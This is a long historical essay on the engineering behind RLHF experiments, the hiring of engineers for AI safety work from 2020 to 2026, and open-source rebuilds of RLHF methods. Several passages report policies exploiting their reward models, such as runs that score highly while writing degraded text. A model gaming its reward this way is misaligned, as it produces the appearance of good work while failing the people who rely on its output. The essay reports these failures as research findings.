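| Model | Small networks, some with two layers of 64 units | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Hardware or computing | One GPU for about a day per Atari run | Not reported; released code for a smaller model needs eight 32 GB GPUs | About 320 GPU-days for RL on the larger model |
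| Labels | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Up to 60,000 per task | 64,832 |
| Labeling method | Contractors compared two clips during training | Scale AI's freelancers chose among four texts, mostly during training | Contractors trained by the team compared two summaries, in batches |
| Main engineering difficulty | Coordinating three processes and finding bugs that caused no error message | Keeping a live system running and catching bad labels in time | Training several large networks together and managing labelers |

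Computing requirements grew most, from one rented GPU to a cluster with its own maintenance staff. Memory requirements also grew, and the separate value network added to them. Labeling took more work too, because a summary takes minutes to assess and people need training to judge it consistently.

Collecting human feedback in batches was a simpler plan that removed the need for a live system, the hardest software problem of 2019, and it required no exceptional programming. Most of the difficult engineering that remained was common to any project with large language models. The part specific to human feedback was now mainly a website, a set of instructions and regular contact with about 80 labelers.

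## GPT-3 and the call for great engineers, 2020 to 2022

In the autumn of 2020, soon after the summarization results came out, Christiano advertised for engineers and researchers to extend the work. OpenAI was by then selling access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 26 times as many as the larger summarization model. Over the next year and a half, the demand for engineers spread from Christiano's team to new organizations and then into general career advice.

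### One or two openings on Christiano's team

The team worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano (2020), in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, described it as "bottlenecked by excellent researchers and engineers." He thought GPT-3 was similar enough to the advanced AI he worried about for his team to study the main problems without relying on speculation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to care, because GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, while customers mostly wanted a system that would try to help them.

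About 60 percent of the team's effort went into tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate unaided, such as summarizing more text than a labeler has time to read. The team planned to use weaker models that worked on short passages to help people judge stronger models that worked on long ones. Christiano called the idea "conceptually straightforward" but expected significant engineering problems. The team split the rest of its effort equally between improving the model that customers used and research that was more conceptual.

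Engineers would mainly write code for training and for passing work to about 70 labelers. The training code had to support experiments that nobody had thought of yet and remain a solid base for 6 to 12 months, although only one to three people maintained most parts of it. The labeling website of 2020 was becoming a system in which several people worked on a task in stages. The software might take a passage from a book, collect several people's answers to questions about it, run a language model on those answers and show the result to someone else for evaluation. It also had to track each person's speed and quality and assign the work.

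The bottleneck involved few positions, since the team had seven members and planned to hire one or two more over the coming months. Christiano said strong engineers with no background in machine learning could apply, but he did not promise that the team would handle their applications well. When a reader asked for the quickest way to learn the necessary skills, the reply was a link to the 2018 interview with Ziegler and Olsson.

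### Cotra's case for more projects of this kind

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted many more people to do similar work. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) gave the example of medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from so much text about illness that it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a question as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people could train such a model to give its best advice when it knew more about the subject than they did.

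The 2020 summarization paper was the closest existing example she knew of. Its models wrote better summaries than Reddit users had, though labelers could still judge the results. She proposed going further with a method she called sandwiching. For example, researchers might first use feedback from expert programmers to train a model to write short programs. They would then try to reach the same quality using feedback only from people who cannot program, helped by other models or by a way of dividing up the problem. Researchers could compare the results with the expert-trained model to see how close they had come.

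Cotra expected much of this work to consist of software and machine learning engineering, dealing with contractors, and common-sense problem-solving. A lead researcher would choose the direction, while others could handle day-to-day tasks under that person. She guessed that a strong generalist with a software background could retrain in 6 to 12 months and start contributing. Olsson's 2018 guide had suggested a shorter period, but only to become ready to apply for a job.

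She also expected the tools themselves to be valuable. The success of later methods might depend on details such as how much practice the labelers had, how researchers worded the questions, and whether a team could collect good feedback without first building its own system. OpenAI's team had spent three years learning such details.

But only a few organizations offered this kind of work, and Cotra saw the lack of places to do it as a big bottleneck. She was speaking for herself, and Open Philanthropy was not yet asking for grant applications on the topic. In early 2021, a capable engineer convinced by her argument might have had almost nowhere to apply.

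### Redwood Research builds on the summarization project

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was one of the new places. By October 2021 it had ten staff, and Christiano was one of three board members. Shlegeris, who had come from MIRI, was its chief technology officer. The technical team included Weinstein-Raun, also from MIRI, and Ziegler, from OpenAI's preference-learning team.

Christiano had suggested the general idea for the project. Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research's current project*, compared it to the summarization work, but said it focused on the worst output instead of the average one. The team wanted a language model to continue fiction without ever describing an injury, and with almost no loss of quality. Contractors labeled thousands of possible continuations, and the team trained a classifier on those labels to predict whether a person would say that someone had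 been hurt. The software then generated continuations until the classifier accepted one. In a second stage, the team planned to train a single model to produce acceptable continuations directly, probably by RL with the classifier as the reward model.

Some of the team's difficulties resembled those of the earlier experiments. The team trained its text generator on the first part of a large fan fiction collection, sorted alphabetically by file name. Almost all of those stories turned out to be about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a prompt ended with a character being asked for his name, the model answered "Alex" about 70 percent of the time.

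The jobs that Redwood advertised came with sample tasks:

| Machine learning engineering and research | Infrastructure engineering |
|---|---|
| Limit the size of training updates, then search for the best settings | Build a web page where contractors choose the more coherent of two continuations |
| Find out how others train classifiers when one kind of example is rare, and test their methods | Make a dashboard of all the searches in progress |
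| Estimate a quantity from flawed data and work out how biased the estimate is | Split training across several GPUs |

Some of the infrastructure work did not require much professional experience. In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, Shlegeris (2021) said that Redwood wanted people who could build web systems quickly, and that some hobbyists with a lot of Python and web programming experience were qualified. He did not think a project like the summarization paper depended on having the very best machine learning researchers. He said it also took "lots of random stuff," such as deciding how to give labelers feedback. He had the impression that machine learning researchers tended to avoid working with labelers because it was annoying.

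Engineers may not have been what the field lacked most. When a reader asked about Redwood's likely bottlenecks over the next five years, Shlegeris first named people who could lead machine learning projects, carry them out and reason about which problems to attack. He then named a shortage of compelling projects, which he attributed to underdeveloped theory, and the difficulty of keeping a growing organization coordinated. Christiano (2021) said in *AMA*, an online question session, that he had recently left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions.

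Engineers and research leaders are hard to rank because each makes the other more useful. An engineer can contribute quickly once someone has defined a project, as Olsson argued in 2018, and a researcher with a good plan but no one to build it will make slow progress. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with the models of 2021. He could imagine ten or more remaining projects as helpful as the 2017 experiment or the 2020 one. If he was right, there was enough work for many engineers, but someone still had to find those projects and show they were worth doing. Thomas saw a need for tractable projects as well as for people and institutions to employ them.

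Redwood also began to train engineers. In *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Habryka and Shlegeris (2021) announced a three-week, all-expenses-paid course in modern machine learning engineering, to be taught in January 2022 by engineers from alignment organizations. The organizers planned for about 20 participants but received about 500 applications, so they made room for more. Shlegeris and Nadeau (2022) reported in *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* that 28 people took part and that several were working full-time on alignment by May.

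It is hard to know how much the course contributed to those careers. The organizers had invited students and young professionals, but also people with a track record in alignment who wanted to improve their machine learning skills. Some participants may have taken such jobs without it.

### Jones's appeal from Anthropic

In November 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, made the broadest case yet for hiring engineers in AI safety. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, Jones (2021) wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organizations felt the same. Anthropic also wanted more researchers and operations staff, but Jones stressed that engineers were the bottleneck. He was looking for people who could write pull requests for major machine learning libraries, "as this is what all our research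 reduces to." A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which its maintainers review before accepting.

Jones's explanation began with GPT-3, which did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks and plausibly already had some of the problems that people feared in more advanced systems. Safety researchers could now run experiments on a real system, when before they could only make predictions. Those experiments required hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size. By comparison, OpenAI's released version of the 2017 system was short enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

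The change also meant that engineers and researchers had to work together from the start, because with large language models even a prototype needed serious engineering. Previously, as Jones described it, researchers had made a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. Anthropic made no hard distinction between the two groups. Some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying how models learned and trying variations in their design, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that let programs on different machines call each other. Jones also pointed out that the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper were engineers.

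Jones told engineers that if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a new feature to a major machine learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it, the main safety laboratories wanted to interview them immediately. The only firm requirements were to be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Experience with distributed or numerical systems helped, as did an interest in AI safety and the ability to read current research papers, but several people at Anthropic had only one of these advantages or none. All of Anthropic's engineers had been great software engineers before they moved into AI safety.

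Jones was also recruiting. In a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Jones called the appeal a "long-form pitch for the role." An employer that announces a shortage may attract more applicants, and it loses little if the shortage turns out to be mild. Jones published no figures on vacancies, applicants or how long jobs took to fill. Support from elsewhere came mostly from other recruiters. An employee of Cohere, a company that sells language models, replied that technical talent was a major bottleneck for its safety team too, and that the team was growing fast.

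Spending is better evidence of a shortage. Redwood paid to house and teach 28 people for three weeks, which would have been a strange use of staff time if suitable engineers were easy to find. By early 2022, the leading safety laboratories were also offering pay comparable to that at large technology companies. Ziegler had described a similar difficulty at OpenAI in 2018, so the problem was probably not new. This evidence doesn't show how large the shortage was, but it makes it unlikely that talk of a shortage was purely promotional.

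One reader of the appeal, a self-taught programmer who had spent four years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety, felt that the field called the situation an emergency but had room only for exceptional programmers who could live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic required people to work in its office, though it sponsored visas. A parent who could work only part-time from home did not apply. Another reader, with more than five years of ordinary experience, asked how to become the kind of engineer Jones was looking for. Jones had meant to publish advice on this alongside the appeal but found the subject much harder than expected.

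Redwood's figures also support this, since about one applicant in eighteen got a place. Employers can be short of great engineers while rejecting hundreds of applicants if they will take only a few of them. But Redwood turned away many people who seemed "very promising and competent" because it had no space. It had too few experienced people available to teach them, a limit Olsson had already noticed at Google in 2018.

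Ought, the nonprofit that had advertised for a research engineer in Olsson's guide, accepted Jones's argument but thought it was too narrow, because AI safety also needed "great product builders," including designers, product managers and web developers. Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant, and had released a tool that shows how a language model works through a complicated question in smaller steps. A web developer could make those steps easy to follow, which might help people notice bad reasoning. A product manager had to decide when users needed a quick answer and when they should see how the system had reached it. Another job was to build software that recorded every request to a language model and its answer, so that Ought could later train a cheaper model on them.

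Ought was also recruiting, and its argument applies best to organizations with a product. But Christiano's system for 70 labelers was close to being a product. Its users could misunderstand a question or lose time on a badly designed page, and their answers determined what the model learned. Someone skilled at product design might have improved those answers more than a distributed systems specialist could, though nobody tested this.

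### A new reason to become a software engineer

80,000 Hours had recommended software engineering for years, but mainly for other reasons. Its *New in-depth profile on software engineering* (2015) listed skills in short supply, flexible hours and good pay, with many people in the US starting on $100,000. The skills could lead to startups, finance or research. The organization was then well known for suggesting that some people "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income.

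The replacement, *Software engineering* (Hilton, 2022), came out on February 4, 2022, and reported a shortage of software engineers "at the cutting edge of research into AI safety." Hilton thought that even people who could earn high salaries would probably do more good by working directly on an important problem than by donating. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, has a reference entry on *Software engineering*. Its edit history shows that an older version described the career as suited to earning to give and building skills. Editors changed this to say that the most promising path was direct work on AI safety or at highly effective organizations. They left the overall rating at "sometimes recommended," so 80,000 Hours had changed its reasons for recommending the career more than how strongly it recommended it.

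Hilton's case for engineers in AI safety rested partly on the cost of experiments. A single experiment with a very large neural network could cost millions of dollars, so a small gain in efficiency could be worth a lot. Summarizing the review for the forum, Hilton cited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who claimed that the company's systems researcher could easily raise its efficiency by at least 10 percent. Many of the organizations in question had budgets of tens of millions of dollars. At one that spent $30 million a year, a 10 percent gain would be worth about $3 million, more than most engineers could donate in a year.

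That figure is best read as an illustration, because Olah was describing one specialist at one company, and the next engineer might find fewer easy improvements. The calculation also holds only if a more efficient organization would use its savings on research as valuable as the rest. A 10 percent gain for an employer doesn't make the job attractive to everyone who could achieve it. An experienced engineer at a large technology company replied to Hilton that someone at the top of the market who left for two years and then returned could lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings.

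80,000 Hours now also believed that moving into a safety-related engineering job without machine learning experience was easier than it had thought when it published Olsson's guide. It advised engineers who could choose a specialty to consider distributed systems, numerical systems or security. Most of the jobs were in back-end work, though some involved building the pages that collect judgments from labelers. Engineers who could add a feature to a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work could probably apply directly to the main safety laboratories. Hilton also warned that engineers might increase the risks by speeding up AI development in general.

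The test repeated Jones's almost word for word, and Jones was the first of 13 people Hilton thanked for discussions and comments. Another was Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic and the second author of the GPT-3 paper. Hilton had also spoken to people at other organizations, many of whom said they had difficulty hiring extremely talented engineers. The review is good evidence of what employers were telling career advisers in early 2022, but weaker evidence that the employers were right, because much of it came from people who were hiring.

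### GPT-3 or the preference experiments

The people who called for engineers between 2020 and 2022 gave different accounts of what had created the need.

| Who | Part played by GPT-3 | Part played by the preference experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2020 | The system his team wanted to align | The work his team was continuing |
| Cotra, 2021 | Her main example of a model worth aligning | The closest existing project to what she proposed |
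| Shlegeris, 2021 | One of the models that generated text | The pattern for Redwood's first project |
| Jones, 2021 | The reason safety research needed engineers | Not mentioned |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | A reason for the rapid growth of safety experiments | Only as jobs collecting data from people |

Jones and Hilton both attributed safety research's need for so many engineers to GPT-3 and the success of large models. Neither credited learning from human preferences. Since theirs were the two most influential appeals for engineers, this omission counts against treating the early preference-learning experiments as the main source of the demand.

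Jones's history was too abrupt, since OpenAI's safety team had been running experiments and hiring engineers for them well before GPT-3. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, gave a more cautious account in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He thought that models with at least some of the worrying properties of future systems had appeared in the previous couple of years and might not have existed five years earlier. This fits the record better, because experiments were possible before GPT-3, but GPT-3 persuaded more people that the results would matter.

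GPT-3 would also help explain the size of the later demand for engineers. Even the summarization project's final RL run probably cost only tens of thousands of dollars. Hilton's argument for efficiency depended on experiments that cost millions, which were possible only with much larger models. Many of these experiments had nothing to do with human feedback. Anthropic's researchers were also trying to understand how language models work internally, predict how their abilities would change with size, and study their effects on society. All of this required engineers who could train and run large models. Amodei compared the models themselves to infrastructure, like a computing cluster on which the safety research was built.

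The preference experiments more clearly influenced what some of the engineers were hired to do. Christiano's team and Redwood both needed software for labelers, reward models or classifiers trained on the labelers' answers, and people who could find out why training had failed. Cotra guessed that if Christiano had not led the summarization work, nobody would have published a human feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. If she was right, the projects modeled on his would otherwise have started later or looked different.

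The link through people is even stronger. Tom Brown was an author of the 2017 and 2019 preference papers and the first author of the GPT-3 paper. Amodei was an author of all three preference papers, and his website credits him with leading the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-inventing RLHF. Both helped found Anthropic, the company from which Jones made the appeal.

Shared motives connect the two projects more closely than shared authors do. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up," because earlier models had not been smart enough for it. Another co-founder added, and Amodei agreed, that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI progress so that people would take its concerns seriously. Amodei had told a journalist much the same in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, when he said he wanted a language model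 strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. The earlier statement matters because founders of a company that builds large models have an interest in describing that work as safety research, and people often tidy up their motives in hindsight.

If Amodei's account is right, the preference experiments helped cause GPT-3, and some of the demand that Jones attributed to GPT-3 traces back to them, though it is difficult to say how much. OpenAI had other reasons to build larger models, including the prospect of selling access. By 2022, DeepMind and Google had trained large language models of their own, and Amodei believed that groups in China, South Korea and Israel had too. Some laboratory would probably have built a model like GPT-3 within a few years even if nobody at OpenAI had cared about human feedback.

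The timing suggests two separate changes in career advice. The 2018 guide for programmers, published within 18 months of the robot and Atari paper, asked them to spend some months learning machine learning. In 2022, 20 months after GPT-3 and about ten weeks after Jones's appeal, 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they might not need those extra months. The preference experiments are a likely cause of the first change, though not the only one. GPT-3 better explains the second, because by then employers wanted people who could build and run very large systems, whether or not those systems learned from human feedback.

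## Rebuilding the experiments with open-source tools, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI had turned the summarization method into a product. OpenAI used the method to make GPT-3 do what customers asked, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Over the next four years, people outside OpenAI rebuilt the early experiments, simplified the method and shared their code. Their notes help distinguish the difficulty of the method from the difficulty of working without good tools.

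### From summaries to instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, roughly half as many as in 2020. It chose them with a screening test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers and how well they handled sensitive requests. The contractors first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, a step the summarization team had considered too expensive. They then ranked the models' answers, agreeing with each other about 73 percent of the time, and the rest of the training followed the 2020 method. Most of the requests came from customers trying out earlier versions.

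GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. Training the largest model to imitate the contractors took 4.9 and the RL run took 60, together less than 2 percent of the computing used for GPT-3. Labelers preferred the resulting model's output to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

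RL also made the models worse at some standard tests, including translation from French and questions about a passage. A stronger KL penalty did not fully fix this and greatly reduced the reward. Ouyang and colleagues had more success mixing PPO's updates with ordinary text prediction on GPT-3's original training data.

The method was inexpensive for a company that already had GPT-3 and the machines to run it, but hardware was a much larger obstacle for others. A policy with 175 billion parameters needs about 2,800 GB of memory during training, by the arithmetic used for the 2020 run. That would fill 35 GPUs of 80 GB each before the other networks are loaded.

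### The 2019 code and a small constant

Shengyi Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code in 2023. The original was hard to run. Part of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, so they substituted similar text. The code also depended on an old version of TensorFlow that does not work with newer GPUs. Once the original was running, they could compare it with their version number by number. On the style tasks, their learning curves almost exactly matched OpenAI's.

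One difference came from outside the RLHF code, in how TensorFlow and PyTorch implement the Adam optimizer. Huang and colleagues used PyTorch, with the same Adam settings as the original program. Adam divides each change to a parameter by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been, plus a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. TensorFlow keeps this constant fixed, while PyTorch uses a version of the formula in which, with Adam's usual settings, the constant is in effect about 30 times smaller at first and grows during training. Dividing by a smaller number produces a bigger change, so the PyTorch policy moved faster at the beginning.

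| Early in training | OpenAI's original | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Tokens that reached PPO's limit | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |

This made little difference to the smallest GPT-2. With the largest, the KL divergence rose as high as 17.5 in one run, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. An engineer who copied every setting from OpenAI's paper would still have had this problem and could not have found the cause in the paper.

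Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce the 2019 summaries. The reward rose during training, but the policy did not become the reliable copier that Ziegler and colleagues had described. Each run took almost four days, so they decided not to continue.

### The 2020 summaries, with four random seeds

For their next project, Huang and others considered rebuilding InstructGPT but chose the 2020 summarization work because summaries are short and mistakes in them are easier to spot. Hugging Face published the result in March 2024 as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. It lists 25 details that a reader of the original paper might miss.

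Several of them concern how a summary ends. The policy always writes a fixed number of tokens, and the software then cuts the text at an end marker. The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at that marker. In one summary that Huang and colleagues print, the score is 0.65 at the marker but between −7 and −2 at most earlier words. A program that reads the score one word too early will therefore train the policy on a meaningless score. If a summary has no end marker, the software gives it a fixed score of −1, which also trains the policy to finish within the token limit.

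Programmers often pad short texts to a standard length with the same token that marks the end of a text. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to write the end marker and tends to keep generating text when it should stop. Adding a separate padding token to the vocabulary fixes this.

Another detail is to switch off dropout, which had caused one of Rahtz's worst bugs in 2018. Dropout makes the old and new probabilities that PPO compares differ at random even before the first update, and PPO treats these differences as changes in the policy.

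Some choices only appeared to affect quality. Rescaling the rewards within each batch, as OpenAI's 2019 code did, made the summaries shorter, and the judge chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, rescaling made little difference to the judge's choices.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, used as the judge, preferred the best summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's labelers had preferred its 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 70 percent of the time, but the figures are hard to compare because the judges were different. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and model size, whereas OpenAI had searched for the best one each time. To fit the largest run on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, they kept the reward model and the reference model in the machine's main memory.

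They also trained each size with four random seeds and published the failures. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These two scored highest of the small runs on the measure PPO was maximizing, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20 percent of the time. One policy had started writing whole sentences without spaces. The code was correct and the settings were the same as in the other runs, but the small reward model was easy to exploit. It agreed with GPT-3.5's choices only about 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

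### Training on comparisons directly

By then many teams had stopped using PPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) had shown how to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model or RL.

Their method, known as DPO, starts from the same formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty that the GPT-2 team had compared with PPO in 2019. The formula normally leads from scores to a policy, but it also works in the other direction. If p is the policy's probability for a text and q is the original model's, then

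score = β × log(p / q) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Any policy therefore implies a set of scores. The constant is practically impossible to compute, because it involves every text the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and both texts in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant cancels out. What remains is a penalty that needs nothing except the two networks' probabilities:

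penalty = −log( exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) )

Here a is β × log(p / q) for the text the person chose, and b is the same for the text they rejected. Before training, p equals q for both texts, so a and b are zero, the predicted chance of the person's choice is 50 percent and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose the policy then becomes 20 times as likely to write the chosen text and half as likely to write the rejected one. With β at 0.1, a is 0.30 and b is −0.07, so the predicted chance rises to 59 percent and the penalty falls to 0.53. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could start producing nonsense.

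DPO needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the original model. That would cut memory from 268 GB to 134 GB, based on the estimate for the 2020 run. The policy also generates no text during training, so the work resembles ordinary supervised learning, which far more engineers know how to do.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries, using a model with 6 billion parameters and the comparisons OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's 57 percent of the time. People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58 percent of the time.

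That is a small advantage over one version of PPO, and PPO's results depend heavily on details like those above, so DPO's gain in quality is much more open to dispute than its saving in engineering. Hugging Face found that the scores implied by a DPO policy predicted new comparisons less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes. In its basic form, DPO also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, and the 2017 experiment had shown that early labels may not cover what a policy does later in training.

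Some researchers simplified RL instead of removing it. In 2024 Hugging Face added the RLOO method to its software. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. This average replaces the separate value network used in 2020. According to Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), RLOO used 50 to 70 percent less GPU memory than PPO, ran two to three times as fast and consistently did better than DPO.

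### A shared library

Hugging Face's software, TRL, started as a research project around the time of the original experiments, and people now download it 3 million times a month, according to the company's *TRL v1.0* (2026). It includes more than 75 methods for training a language model after its initial training, and some can run on one GPU. To try DPO on a set of comparisons, a user can load a ready-made trainer instead of writing one.

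As late as 2024, Lambert, who had worked on TRL, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that some prominent friends in the field considered all the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF "largely broken." Part of the trouble was that the methods kept changing. The reward model was essential to PPO and unnecessary for DPO, then returned as a program that checks whether an answer to a math or coding problem is right. TRL's developers concluded that they should avoid general designs and accept duplicated code, since any structure built around one method would soon be out of date. The trainers they promise to keep stable include DPO and RLOO but not PPO, which is still available.

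Users of a library still have to judge for themselves whether a run is going well. Hugging Face admits that training is "still too often driven by vibes", with people watching the curves, reading a few samples and persuading themselves that it works. Its developers plan to add automatic warnings, for example when all the answers to a prompt earn nearly the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from. In *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, Lambert still covers debugging, numerical stability and what to monitor.

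### Labels from AI models

The other large expense in 2020 was the thousands of hours of labeling. Developers now often give a language model written instructions and ask it to choose between two outputs. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues relied entirely on a model's choices.

Rafailov and colleagues checked how well GPT-4 judged Reddit summaries. When comparing summaries from DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 to 70 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65 percent).

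The overall result still depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked GPT-4 only which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's 47 percent of the time, so PPO appeared slightly ahead. GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When the instructions also asked which summary was more concise, DPO's share rose to 54 percent, closer to the 58 percent that people gave it. The researchers discovered the effect of the wording only because they had also asked people to compare the summaries. AI labeling saves most of the hours, but someone still has to write good instructions and compare the answers with human judgments, which took up much of the summarization team's time in 2020.

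For mathematics and programming, a short script can often replace the judge. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training models to reason in Cantonese. In the first stage of RL, calculating all the rewards for 150 rounds of training took about 11 seconds.

### Long answers

The outputs have become much longer. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent may run programs and read the results many times before it finishes a task. A batch of summaries in 2020 contained at most about 12,000 tokens. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) considers a typical batch of 64 problems with 8 answers each. At 32,000 tokens per answer, that batch contains about 16 million tokens, more than a thousand times as many as the 2020 batch.

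| Tokens per answer | One batch, 7 billion parameters | One batch, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

These are estimates for one H100 GPU, and a run needs hundreds of batches. With eight GPUs, the slowest case still takes about 28 minutes per batch.

More GPUs are only a partial solution because answers vary widely in length. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, found that the longest 1 percent of answers were over ten times as long as the median. A model writes one token at a time, so extra machines do not make a single long answer finish much sooner. If training waits for the whole batch, most of the GPUs sit idle until the last answer is complete. Discarding the long answers would save time, but they often contain the reasoning most useful for training.

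Engineers have responded by running generation and training at the same time on separate groups of GPUs. One group continuously generates answers and puts them in a queue, while the other trains on whatever is ready and sends back updated parameters. Hugging Face examined 16 open-source libraries built this way. Half rely on Ray, a general tool for coordinating programs across machines.

This arrangement is similar to the live labeling systems that OpenAI's safety team gave up after 2019, partly because they were hard to debug. The slow part is now the model instead of a person, but a fault in any handover can still stop the run or spoil it without anyone noticing.

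By the time a long answer is finished, the policy has changed, so training uses text from an older version. PPO could already handle small differences between versions, since it makes several updates on the same batch, but larger ones need a rule. Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan keep several versions of the policy running at once, so that the version that begins an answer also finishes it, and they limit how many versions old an answer may be. In tests on public benchmarks, this made training up to 2.12 times as fast as waiting for every answer. Meituan used the system on thousands of chips to train a model with 560 billion parameters.

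PipelineRL, a system from the software company ServiceNow, updates the model's parameters while it is still generating answers, so the end of an answer may come from a newer policy than the beginning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that PipelineRL reached about the same final performance as the more common approach with noticeably less computing, because fewer GPUs sat idle.

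With agents, generation also has to wait for other software. *PEARL* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real programs. Producing the attempts took 81.8 percent of the running time, even with four times as many GPUs as training had. Careful scheduling can speed this up. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that letting more attempts run at once, without opening more test environments, raised output from 147 to 410 tokens per second. Moving generation and training onto separate GPUs then made each round about twice as fast.

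### Prices in 2025 and 2026

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports a PPO run on the same Reddit posts that took 5 hours and 16 minutes. The run closely matches the 2020 experiment in method and task. Running time is only a rough guide to cost, because it depends on the hardware and the size of the model. *PocketRL* (2026) estimates that RL on a model with 7 billion parameters would take 10.9 hours and cost $7.01 on one RTX 5090, a graphics card made for gaming.

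OpenAI's 2020 run on a model of nearly the same size cost very roughly $30,000. The two runs are not equivalent, because the PocketRL figure is projected from ten updates and the program compresses the gradients to fit training in 21.5 GiB of memory, while OpenAI trained two full networks with 32-bit numbers. But even if the projection were ten times too low, the new run would cost less than 1 percent as much as OpenAI's. Faster chips account for part of the difference, and better software for much of the rest. This suggests that most of the difficulty of fitting and running the 2020 experiment was temporary.

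Small groups can now do safety research that once required a large laboratory. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested ways of building safe behavior into models before their final training, and its experiments took about 15 days on a workstation with four GPUs.

Finding out why a run has failed has not become easier in the same way, and long answers increase the compute that each failure uses. Fine-tuning InstructGPT took little compute compared with training the original model. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, whose developers started from existing models, successful RL runs took 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as many as all the other training stages combined, and failed attempts took another 775.

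## Hiring and career advice as AI agents take on research engineering, 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 career review *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours told strong software engineers that they could apply "right now" for jobs in empirical AI safety research, even without a background in machine learning. The organization was still giving the same advice in August 2026. By then, coding agents, which are language models that write, run and fix programs with little supervision, were doing a growing share of the work that safety teams had hired engineers to do.

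### Advice from before the agents

80,000 Hours divides the jobs into research leads, who propose projects and manage a team, and contributors, who carry out the research. Contributors to empirical work are often software engineers and must be very good at programming. Leads spend less time on code and need better judgment about what to study. 80,000 Hours thinks leads probably have more impact in general, but that how well a job suits the person matters more.

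Becoming a lead takes longer. The vast majority of leads have a PhD, and getting into a top-20 doctoral program in machine learning probably requires a couple of published papers. For engineers, 80,000 Hours repeats Jones's 2021 test, which is to write a difficult feature or bug fix for a major machine learning library. It also cites Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably want to interview anyone who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

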